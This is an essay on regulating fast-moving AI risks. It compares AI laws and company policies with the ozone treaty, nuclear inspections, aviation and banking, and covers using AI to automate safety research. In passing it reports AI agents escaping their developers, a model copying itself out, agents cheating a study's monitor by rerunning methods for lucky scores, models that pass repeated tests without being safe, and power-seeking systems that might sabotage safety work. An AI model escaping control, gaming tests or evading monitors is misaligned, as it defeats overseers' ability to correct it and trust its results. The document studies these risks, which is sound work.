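Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their riskier work that summer after their agents had escaped, so the newsletter Transformer was premature in calling Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses". But outsiders can't rely on a pause that a company is free to skip. California's law, SB 53, wouldn't have prevented a change like Anthropic's either, because it lets a company weaken its published framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

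### Appearances, capture and idle powers

Rules can also fail while still formally in force. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how organisations adopt official structures that make them look responsible, then keep those structures apart from their daily work. Paz applies a similar idea to AI, describing a regime of "compliance without control" in which companies produce documents, audits and certificates, and officials infer from these that the danger is under control.

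In September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement. These rules may not be applied, because the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, though Trump called it "morally binding".

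A company could appoint the committee and the auditor within weeks without changing any decision about training or release. It could also take them seriously, and an auditor with full access might find problems that the company's own staff had missed. A good test would be whether an auditor's objection ever delays a profitable model, but after two months it's too early to expect an answer.

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971. Officials who get most of their information from an industry can come to share its view of what is reasonable, so capture can happen without bribery.

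The Omnibus is a small example of how this could begin. The original Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The amended version requires only that they take measures to support such understanding, and states that they needn't guarantee any particular level. The regulation justifies the change by citing "experience shared by stakeholders" and data on the burden for smaller firms. The companies that bear a duty have the most reason to take part in a consultation about it, whereas people harmed by an untrained user may never learn that the duty existed.

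That doesn't prove capture. The original duty may well have been excessive for a small shop that uses a chatbot, and a captured legislature would be unlikely to have added new bans or insisted on fixed dates. The risk is greater for the most advanced models, where officials depend on developers for basic facts. Uuk reports on an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

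A regulator can also fail to use a power it has, as bank supervisors sometimes have. The AI Office could end up doing the same. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Office's inquiry as the first test of the rules, and by late November the Commission was still gathering information. The open letter urges it to use all its powers, from evaluating models to imposing fines and removing models from the market.

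Unused powers can still influence companies that expect the regulator to use them. Suppose a company with a turnover of $40 billion could be fined 3 per cent of it, or $1.2 billion. The expected cost is $12 million, or less than three hours' revenue, if its managers think there is a 1 per cent chance of the full fine, and $600 million, or more than five days' revenue, if they think the chance is 50 per cent. Only in the second case would the law give them much reason to delay a launch.

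Four months is too short to conclude that the EU will never go further. Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are possible. She also said several American states were already investigating. But each month without a decision gives companies more reason to assume the lower figure.

### When prevention fails

Most of these rules aim to prevent failures, and Mengesha argues that companies have concentrated too much on prevention. Their policies cover how they will test models, when they will hold back a release and how they will restrict use, but include very little about how companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and governments would act together once a dangerous system was loose. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap.

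The gap has an economic cause. A company that slows down, or keeps staff and equipment ready for emergencies, pays the whole cost itself, while everyone shares the benefit. It therefore does less of both than would be best for society. Publishing its plans also leaves it less free to decide later and less able to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Players could cooperate when they knew exactly how much was needed, but cooperation collapsed when the amount was uncertain, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. AI companies face similar uncertainty because they disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies and don't know what their rivals would do on reaching it.

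Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of possible crises, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but can't improve itself further. Each company and agency would file a plan in advance, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and organise exercises to practise them. Companies might receive benefits such as access to public computing power for good plans, and forfeit a bond if they failed to act on them. This extends the if-then commitment from single companies to a group of companies and agencies.

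The Hugging Face attack supports the diagnosis. An agreed procedure for contacting each other might have saved OpenAI and Hugging Face several days of separate investigation, though the attack was already over. Reporting laws only partly solve this problem. California, New York and the EU each require companies to report serious incidents, but to different authorities and by different deadlines, and a report doesn't settle who should do what next.

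Mengesha hasn't tested the proposal and acknowledges that it could fail in several ways. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't or don't intend to carry out, industry might influence the choice of scenarios, and everyone might mistake a full register for real readiness. Exercises would help with the first and last problems, because a plan that exists only on paper tends to fail when people try to follow it.

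### Slow laws with faster details

In response to the table of dates, defenders of regulation can reasonably argue that a law doesn't need to change quickly if it sets general duties and lets a faster body work out the details. Legislators then have to act only once, and that body can revise the details as often as necessary.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is the best evidence for this. The AI Act sets out broad duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, and the Code explains how a company can fulfil them. Experts drafted and published the Code in ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025, whereas the Act took more than three years. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, so revising them takes one fewer step.

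The Commission can also change some details of the Act, including the thresholds that determine which models face the strictest duties. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If a hazard doubles every four months, three months is three-quarters of a doubling time and six months is one and a half, which alone exceeds the theoretical limit of 1.44. In an emergency, this route could be much quicker if both institutions said early that they wouldn't object.

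But the same method failed for the high-risk duties. The Act left their technical details to European standards organisations, which were supposed to be quicker and more expert than legislators. They fell so far behind that the EU had to postpone the duties. The Code was late too, though only by about two months. Delegation therefore saves time only if the body given the work is faster than the legislature and has a deadline that matters.

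California delegates even more by leaving the details to the companies, as Karnofsky suggests. This is the fastest arrangement, but it gives the most discretion to the companies, which have the strongest interest in lenient rules. An independent agency has less of a conflict of interest, but it needs staff, technical skill and access to the companies' records to keep up.

The Omnibus gives the AI Office some of this for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models. The office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and explanations of how it works, and order a company to keep its data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. But if a national authority asks the office to act against such a system, the office has up to four months just to say whether it will.

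## How has feedback regulation performed in other fields?

Other fields have used feedback regulation for decades. Five cases show what helped and what went wrong, but they are too few to show how often it succeeds. Three are broadly successful: the treaty that protects the ozone layer, the inspections that look for secret nuclear weapons programmes, and a confidential system for reporting mistakes in aviation. The other two, the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX and the supervision of the bank Credit Suisse, failed.

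| Case | Speed of the hazard | Delay before correction | Who supplied the information | Who could act | Did the rules change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Emissions could have doubled in 20 to 23 years | 2 years from the discovery of the ozone hole to a treaty | Independent scientists | The treaty's member states | Yes, repeatedly |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | About a decade of secret work | About 9 years to discovery, then 6 to new inspection rules | Iraq, then inspectors, spies and a defector | The nuclear agency's board and the UN Security Council | Yes, for states that accept them |
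| Aviation reporting | A mistake can recur on any flight | Staff now screen reports within days, but repairs can take much longer | Pilots, controllers and mechanics | Regulators, airlines and manufacturers | Yes, to protect people who report |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes in 132 days | 135 days from the first crash to the US grounding | Mostly Boeing | The US aviation regulator | Yes, in 2020 |
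| Credit Suisse | Years of decline, then a run lasting days | Years | The bank and its supervisor's inspectors | The supervisor, central bank and government | The government proposed changes in 2025 |

### The ozone treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

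The first version of the Montreal Protocol required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, but it included a procedure for going further. Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years. The treaty's text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), then allows member states to adjust the limits. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can bind every member, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries present and voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

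The members soon used this procedure to tighten the limits for developed countries:

| Schedule agreed in | CFC use allowed in 1995, compared with 1986 | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 80% | None |
| 1990 | 50% | 2000 |
| 1992 | 25% | 1996 |

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes agreed at seven meetings. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) committed the members to a review in 1992 aimed at speeding up the schedule. According to the chronology in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a new scientific assessment came out a year before each of the first three rounds of changes. Cheaper substitutes also helped by lowering the cost of stricter limits.

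Regulators under the treaty also had plenty of time to respond. NOAA describes an extreme scenario in which uncontrolled emissions of ozone-depleting gases grow by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year, doubling in 20 to 23 years. The theoretical limit on delay, 1.44 doubling times, would then be at least 29 years. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that adjustments agreed on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996. That eight-month delay is about a thirtieth of the doubling time in NOAA's scenario, but a hazard that doubles every four months would double twice in the same period.

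Independent measurement later exposed cheating. Countries had reportedly stopped making CFCs for most uses by 2010, but scientists sampling the air found unexpected emissions of CFC-11 between 2012 and 2017. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* recounts that they traced about 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. Official production figures could not have revealed the problem, because the producers had not reported what they made. The emissions have fallen significantly since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023), but NOAA finds the gaps in monitoring too large to tell whether all the unexpected emissions have stopped.

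The treaty's members also had to correct its side effects. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do little harm to ozone but can be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the members agreed to phase down HFCs too.

Down To Earth's *Earth's protective layer on track to return to 1980s levels by mid-century* (2025) reports that the treaty has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the controlled substances. But the gases already in the air will persist for decades, and NOAA expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066. Weather can also hide the improvement. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a scientist who estimates that this year's hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had been at their 2000 levels. Someone who judged the treaty by a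 single year's hole could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

### What inspectors and pilots can reveal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't secretly building them. It sets its inspection goals partly by how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a bomb. It aims to detect the diversion of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium, which needs much more work, within a year.

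Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that states had declared, and Iraq passed these checks. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, it had to accept much more intrusive inspections, which uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at a site where the IAEA had been visiting other buildings. The old checks could detect the loss of declared material but were poor at finding undeclared material.

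In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a second-level correction. It requires states to disclose more and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples that can reveal traces of nuclear work. But states can choose whether to accept it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Better detection also can't force a state to comply. In 1992, samples suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspicious sites, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

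In aviation, the problem was instead that the people with the best information feared punishment. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

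The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA staff remove names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

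The scheme collects information that inspectors would probably never find, but people choose what to report, so a rise in reports doesn't prove that a problem is getting worse. NASA also can't order anyone to fix the problems reported. In late 2018, American pilots used the scheme to report problems with the Boeing 737 MAX, including the nose dropping unexpectedly. Airlines kept flying the aircraft until after a second one crashed in March 2019.

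### When the controller doesn't act

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, partly because they know the aircraft best. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing gave the software about four times as much control over the tail as it had first planned. Key FAA officials didn't know this when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

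The first Boeing 737 MAX crash was on 29 October 2018. The FAA warned pilots nine days later, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, on 10 March 2019, brought the death toll to 346. China grounded the aircraft within a day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

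Regulators could therefore ground the fleet quickly once they decided to. The FAA had waited because it thought the risk was tolerable for a few months, and it depended on Boeing for the repair and much of its information. Other regulators didn't have to wait for the FAA, which is an advantage of having several controllers. In 2020, Congress tightened supervision of the employees who certify aircraft for the FAA and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

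Credit Suisse's supervisor, FINMA, later reported that it had carried out 108 on-site inspections of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points for it to correct. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that FINMA expressed concern for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. Customers withdrew more than 110 billion francs in the last three months of 2022. When the run resumed in March 2023, the authorities arranged a takeover by rival bank UBS over a weekend.

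FINMA had reasons to hesitate. The bank's capital, the main measure of its health, was still above the legal minimum and gave no clear signal to close it. Closing such a large bank could also have caused the panic FINMA wanted to prevent. FINMA had no power to impose fines, which might have been a useful step between a reprimand and a drastic intervention. American prompt corrective action depends less on a supervisor's willingness to act, but because it is based on capital, it would not have detected a loss of confidence either.

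### How often do regulators revise their rules?

Agencies often promise to revise their rules in light of evidence. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examined how often American agencies do so, mainly in environmental, health and safety regulation. It looked for programmes that had committed in advance to reconsider a rule and had made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review.

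McCray and colleagues found 32 reported initiatives. They discounted more than half, either because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the initiatives changed nothing substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Of the rest, some changed rules without learning much about their effects. The EU did the same when it postponed its high-risk AI duties. Other initiatives studied the effects of rules but didn't lead to changes. For example, the highway safety agency published studies of how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to revise a rule.

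Only five initiatives, about 16 per cent, passed. They cover air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and human and animal nutrition. The air pollution initiative is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review the science behind its main standards every five years. The agency has often been late, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. But the reviews have changed what it measures. Its standards for soot and dust first covered the total amount in the air, then shifted to the smallest particles, which studies linked most strongly to illness.

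In all five cases, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule, so officials who dislike a finding can't easily rewrite it. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders had imposed these arrangements on the agencies. In aviation, this happened only after a fatal crash. A cargo door blew off a DC-10 in 1972, and the FAA let the manufacturer handle the repair informally. Two years later, the same fault brought down another DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people. Congress then made the national accident investigator independent of the department that includes the FAA. By the time of the survey, the investigator had made more than 10,000 safety recommendations, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80 per cent of them.

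Agencies have understandable reasons to resist scheduled reviews of their rules. Reopening a rule costs money, can make the agency look weak, and makes it harder to insist that companies comply with a rule that may soon change. Companies may prefer a bad rule they can plan around to one that keeps changing. But a scheduled review gives researchers a reason to study whether a rule works, which few people do once a decision looks permanent.

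The survey was informal and preliminary, so 16 per cent is not a reliable estimate for regulation in general. The survey also does not show that the five programmes produced better results than ordinary rules. Its most useful finding for AI is that a review clause often has no effect unless somebody outside the agency can enforce it. Interest in the idea has grown since then. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) describes a 2016 conference that discussed applying it to autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

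### Fifty older mechanisms

Rosenbacke and colleagues sample history much more broadly, listing fifty rules, offices, tools and sayings that help people refuse, check or delay a decision. They label each by the question it bears on. The list includes the Roman veto, quarantine, flight recorders and the annual testing of Britain's coins, which goes back to at least 1282. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory, and nobody may punish them for it.

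They conclude that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others, and they argue from this that one AI company could start by itself. Banking partly supports this. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks supervised each other through their clearing house, which could examine and expel members, and legislators later wrote supervision into law.

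But the list doesn't systematically describe how each mechanism began, so readers can't use it to check the claim. Some entries don't fit the claim, since the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree before either could inspect the other's missile sites, and laws created several other mechanisms for everyone at once.

The sample is also hand-picked. People remember mechanisms that survived, and Rosenbacke and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate principles they already had in mind. The same 50 surviving mechanisms could have come from 60 attempts, which would make one company's first step look promising, or from 5,000, which would make it look hopeless. McCray and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting with every initiative they could find and counting the ones that came to nothing.

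Rosenbacke and colleagues include some failures, such as the 737 MAX, and say their examples are illustrations, not evidence that a mechanism would work for AI. Three of the researchers disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. History has produced many ways to divide authority, but fewer to deal with speed. The researchers label only ten of their fifty examples as mainly about what to do when events move faster than people can check them, although they label another eight as bearing on the whole argument.

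### When corrections make things worse

The economist Milton Friedman argued that even well-meant attempts to stabilize an economy can backfire because they take effect late. Governments try to stimulate the economy in a slump and restrain it in a boom, but they need time to notice a slump and act, and the action needs more time to work. In 1960, Friedman estimated that turning points in money growth came 4 to 29 months before turning points in the economy. Stimulus meant for a slump might therefore arrive during the next boom and make it worse.

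He had set out the mathematics in a 1953 essay. Suppose the economy's natural swings have a typical size of 1, the effects of policy have a typical size of *s*, and *r* is the correlation between them. The size of the swings that remain is given by:

*(remaining swings)² = 1 + s² + 2rs*

Policy reduces the swings only if *r*, the correlation between its effects and the original swings, is below −*s*/2, where *s* is the size of those effects relative to the original swings. A correction as large as the original swings needs a correlation below −0.5, so pushing in the right direction slightly more often than not isn't enough. If the policy's timing is random, *r* is zero and the policy adds to the swings.

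Suppose a problem rises and falls in a regular 12-month cycle, and the correction would cancel it exactly if it arrived on time:

| Delay | Remaining swings, compared with no policy |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 1 month | 52% |
| 2 months | 100% |
| 3 months | 141% |
| 6 months | 200% |

A gentler policy is safer. With a two-month delay, a policy at half strength still makes the swings 13 per cent smaller than they would be with no policy. With a six-month delay, it makes them 50 per cent larger, whereas the full-strength policy doubles them. Variable delays are especially harmful because policymakers can't adjust for them in advance. AI laws can take years to take effect, so they could easily arrive after public concern has moved on or the systems they were written for have disappeared.

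Friedman's remedy was a fixed rule that the central bank increase the money supply at a steady rate. Governments tried money targets in the 1970s and 1980s but abandoned them because the link between money and prices proved unstable. Most central banks now use frequent feedback. The Federal Reserve, for example, normally reviews its interest rate eight times a year. The economy also tends to recover from many disturbances without help, so inaction is safer there than against a hazard that keeps growing. Friedman's argument therefore supports shorter delays and moderate corrections more than it supports leaving AI alone.

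### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that dangerous systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled* will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. A system is complex if its parts affect each other in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to intervene.

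At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. Adding alarms and backups doesn't always help, because they create new interactions. Perrow also thought that operators of complex, tightly coupled systems face contradictory demands, because the complexity requires them to use their own judgement while the tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions immediately.

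A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to manage both. On US Navy aircraft carriers, crews launched and landed jets on a crowded deck with remarkably few serious accidents. They followed the hierarchy in routine work, but under pressure, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. In one often-told story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The commander diverted the aircraft in flight until the crew found the tool, and the next day praised the sailor in front of the crew.

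The two sides can interpret the same record differently, because "very few accidents" is compatible with "an accident eventually". The Berkeley group also chose organisations with good records, so its work doesn't show that others could copy them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two views on American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear war, as the optimists would expect, but he found many alarming near misses and organisations that played them down. He concluded that Perrow's view explained more. In 1962, for example, a guard in Duluth shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence. This set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to nuclear-armed jets before an officer stopped them.

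AI developers resemble Perrow's systems when they connect many agents to shared tools and let them act faster than staff can follow. In one such unexpected interaction, OpenAI's agents turned a software service into a message board. Kolt and colleagues describe how links to other infrastructure could make this worse. A faulty AI system that controls a water supply might cut off cooling to the data centres that run AI systems, causing further failures. Systems in closed or weakly connected environments probably pose less of this risk.

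Developers would look more like aircraft carriers if staff had to report small anomalies, anyone could stop a run without harming their standing, and managers accepted false alarms as reasonable. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a step in this direction. But a carrier's crew practises the same operations repeatedly with aircraft that change slowly, and its commander doesn't lose customers by stopping flights. An AI company would have to develop the same habits while its technology changed every few months and its rivals kept working.

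### What AI has in common with these cases

AI regulators depend on the companies they oversee, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Companies can also use powerful models internally before outsiders know much about them, which resembles Iraq's undeclared work more than an ordinary product launch. Downloaded models remain after their developers stop distributing them, just as CFCs stay in the air after production stops.

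AI development resembles these fields in some encouraging ways. A few companies build the most advanced models, just as a fairly small number of chemical companies made most CFCs, so an agreement wouldn't have to include thousands of producers. Staff at AI companies, like pilots, often see a problem long before a regulator does, and confidential reporting could work for them too. It would be less useful for problems that AI systems concealed from the staff.

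AI differs most from the ozone case in how it can be measured. Scientists can sample the air without a chemical company's permission, and the company can't manipulate the readings the way an AI developer could train a model to do better on a test. Outsiders can estimate an AI company's use of chips and electricity, but they can't predict much about its models' behavior from those estimates. Chemical companies could also earn money from substitutes for CFCs, whereas no developer has an equally profitable substitute for building a more capable model.

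Lessons also stay useful for less time in AI than in aviation, where an airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a repair prevents accidents for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that bank supervisors work within borders that AI crosses, and that a checklist stops working if the system being checked can read it and plan around it.

Stock exchanges are a rare example of controlling something that moves faster than human judgement. Since 1988, American exchanges have had "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices fall by a preset amount. In March 2020 these stopped trading four times, for 15 minutes each time. Circuit breakers work because an exchange sees every price immediately, all trading passes through systems that follow the same rule, and a short pause does little harm. AI regulators have no equally clear number to watch and no way to make every developer stop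 at once.

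## Can checking be made faster, or development slower?

A stock exchange's circuit breaker responds at once and also stops prices from moving while traders think. People who oversee AI would have to speed up corrections and slow the growth of hazards by separate means. The theoretical limit on delay is 1.44 doubling times, so halving the delay helps exactly as much as doubling the doubling time. If a hazard doubles every four months and a correction takes eight, overseers could get within the limit by finishing the correction in four months or by slowing the hazard so that it doubles every eight.

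### Giving the checkers AI as well

Overseers could shorten the delay by having AI do much of the checking. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues for this by comparing two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help researchers build more capable successors. In the other, people improve safety with AI systems they can already use safely, which lets them safely use more capable systems, and so on. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to give people the means to restrain it.

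AI systems could look for cheating in a model's written reasoning, design tests, forecast risks, strengthen computer security or help develop chips that reveal how people are using them. Carlsmith wants this help mainly because capability researchers will use AI anyway. If safety research still depended on people, who are slow and scarce by comparison, it would fall further behind unless somebody slowed development.

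Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is quickly taking over the building of AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, but in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them.

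Carlsmith takes three objections to his plan seriously. People might be unable to tell good safety research from bad. Power-seeking AI systems might do capability research well but sabotage safety research. And a system capable enough to help might also be capable enough to take over, so people would have to make it safe before they could use it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith discloses that he works at Anthropic, though he speaks only for himself.

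People can judge some types of safety research better than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about experiments, which people can evaluate much like other science, and about work they can check with formal mathematics. He worries more about conceptual work, which people can often test only by thinking about the arguments, and on which experts disagree. He would automate the experiments first and use them to develop better ways of checking the rest.

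Even if AI did all this well, it would shorten only part of the delay. Suppose a company needs eight weeks to test a model and four more for its leaders to agree on a correction. If AI makes the tests ten times faster, the total falls from 12 weeks to just under five. However fast the tests become, the total can't fall below four weeks, because the leaders still need that long to decide.

### Can AI do safety research?

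*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) tested the kind of research that is easiest to evaluate. It covered ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could read each other's results.

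The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)*

A model that goes from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. A method that produced no improvement on one test therefore scored zero overall, even if it did well on the others.

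For all ten failures, the agents found methods that also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check would have missed a drop of ten points.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

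Chen and colleagues nevertheless do not call this a direct comparison. The agents could see how a method performed and improve it, while the human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of its lead is luck. If all 150 were equally good and random error typically moved a score by five points, the best would look about 13 points better than it really was. Luck of that size couldn't explain the 65-point difference on deception, but it could explain a small difference. Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

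Another of their experiments comes closer to what a self-improving AI would need. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the model's safety score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released version after Anthropic's full safety training. The result is impressive, but the early version had already received some safety training, and Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to measure its success.

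All of this work concerned failures that researchers already knew how to measure. If a new model had developed a failure that no test covered, the agents would have had nothing to aim for. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days, which would make each experiment much longer. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The study supports Carlsmith's hope for routine safety work, but leaves open whether AI can keep up with the most important dangers.

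### Shared blind spots

The software that approved the agents' code also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the judge in the main study's behavioural audits was another Claude model. Models trained on similar data and rewards can make the same mistakes. If an agent wrongly classifies a training method as harmless, a copy of the same model may approve it for the same reason, without any deception.

Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun a method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. But the count includes only cheating that the monitor recognised. The true number would be about 43 if the monitor catches 90 per cent of cases, and 130 if it catches 30 per cent. Researchers could estimate the share it catches by planting known examples of cheating, but they can plant only the kinds they have thought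 of.

Some of the study's protections don't depend on a model's judgement. The operating system kept the agents from accessing the hidden test, and every agent had to describe its method before seeing the result. Overseers could also use a different company's model to check the work, or have people examine a random sample.

Repeated testing creates another weakness. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog warns that retraining a model repeatedly against the same tests can produce one that passes without being safe. If an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, and developers test 50 unsafe versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 92 per cent. Faster research makes this problem worse unless developers also keep some tests in reserve.

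People who review an AI checker's work can also save time by trusting it too much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) analyses this with a mathematical model:

*time lost = k × (m − 1 − ln m)*

Here *k* is the average time needed to find an error when one exists, and *m* is the factor by which the reviewer underestimates how common errors are. If *k* is 10 minutes and *m* is 3, the reviewer stops about 11 minutes early but lets through errors that do as much harm as losing 20 minutes. The net loss is about nine minutes, though a manager who only timed the reviews would see an improvement.

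### Deciding before the alarm

Overseers can also save time by agreeing beforehand on what will make them act. A stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, so nobody has to debate whether they have fallen far enough. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works similarly within one company. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a version for several companies, in which developers pause together when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

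A trigger removes the time people would spend arguing after an alarm, but not the time before anyone notices the problem. It also still requires human judgement because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, people have to define the trigger, measure it and verify that someone has crossed it. Setting the threshold too low will interrupt safe work, while setting it too high will let danger through.

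### Who can stop the work?

Outsiders would notice problems sooner if they worked inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators, such as METR, access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. A regulator could then learn about an escape from an evaluator at the company instead of from the press.

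Amodei compares these evaluators to supervisors in banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages his plan leaves out, namely independent pay, a known series of escalating responses and the power to act. They propose a stronger role:

| | Embedded evaluator | Supervisor with stop authority |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Like an employee's |
| Funding | Independence not guaranteed by the plan | A fund that all participating companies pay into |
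| If the company disagrees | Can report the dispute | Takes it to a named manager, then the board, then an independent body, with a deadline at each stage |
| Final power | Publishing findings | Stopping specified actions |

The supervisor could stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The company couldn't dismiss the person who holds this power. Each company would also publish who can make these decisions and who can override them.

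The difference matters most when there is little time. A supervisor could stop a dangerous run the day they see it, but an evaluator can only report it, and the run continues until somebody else reads the report and decides to act.

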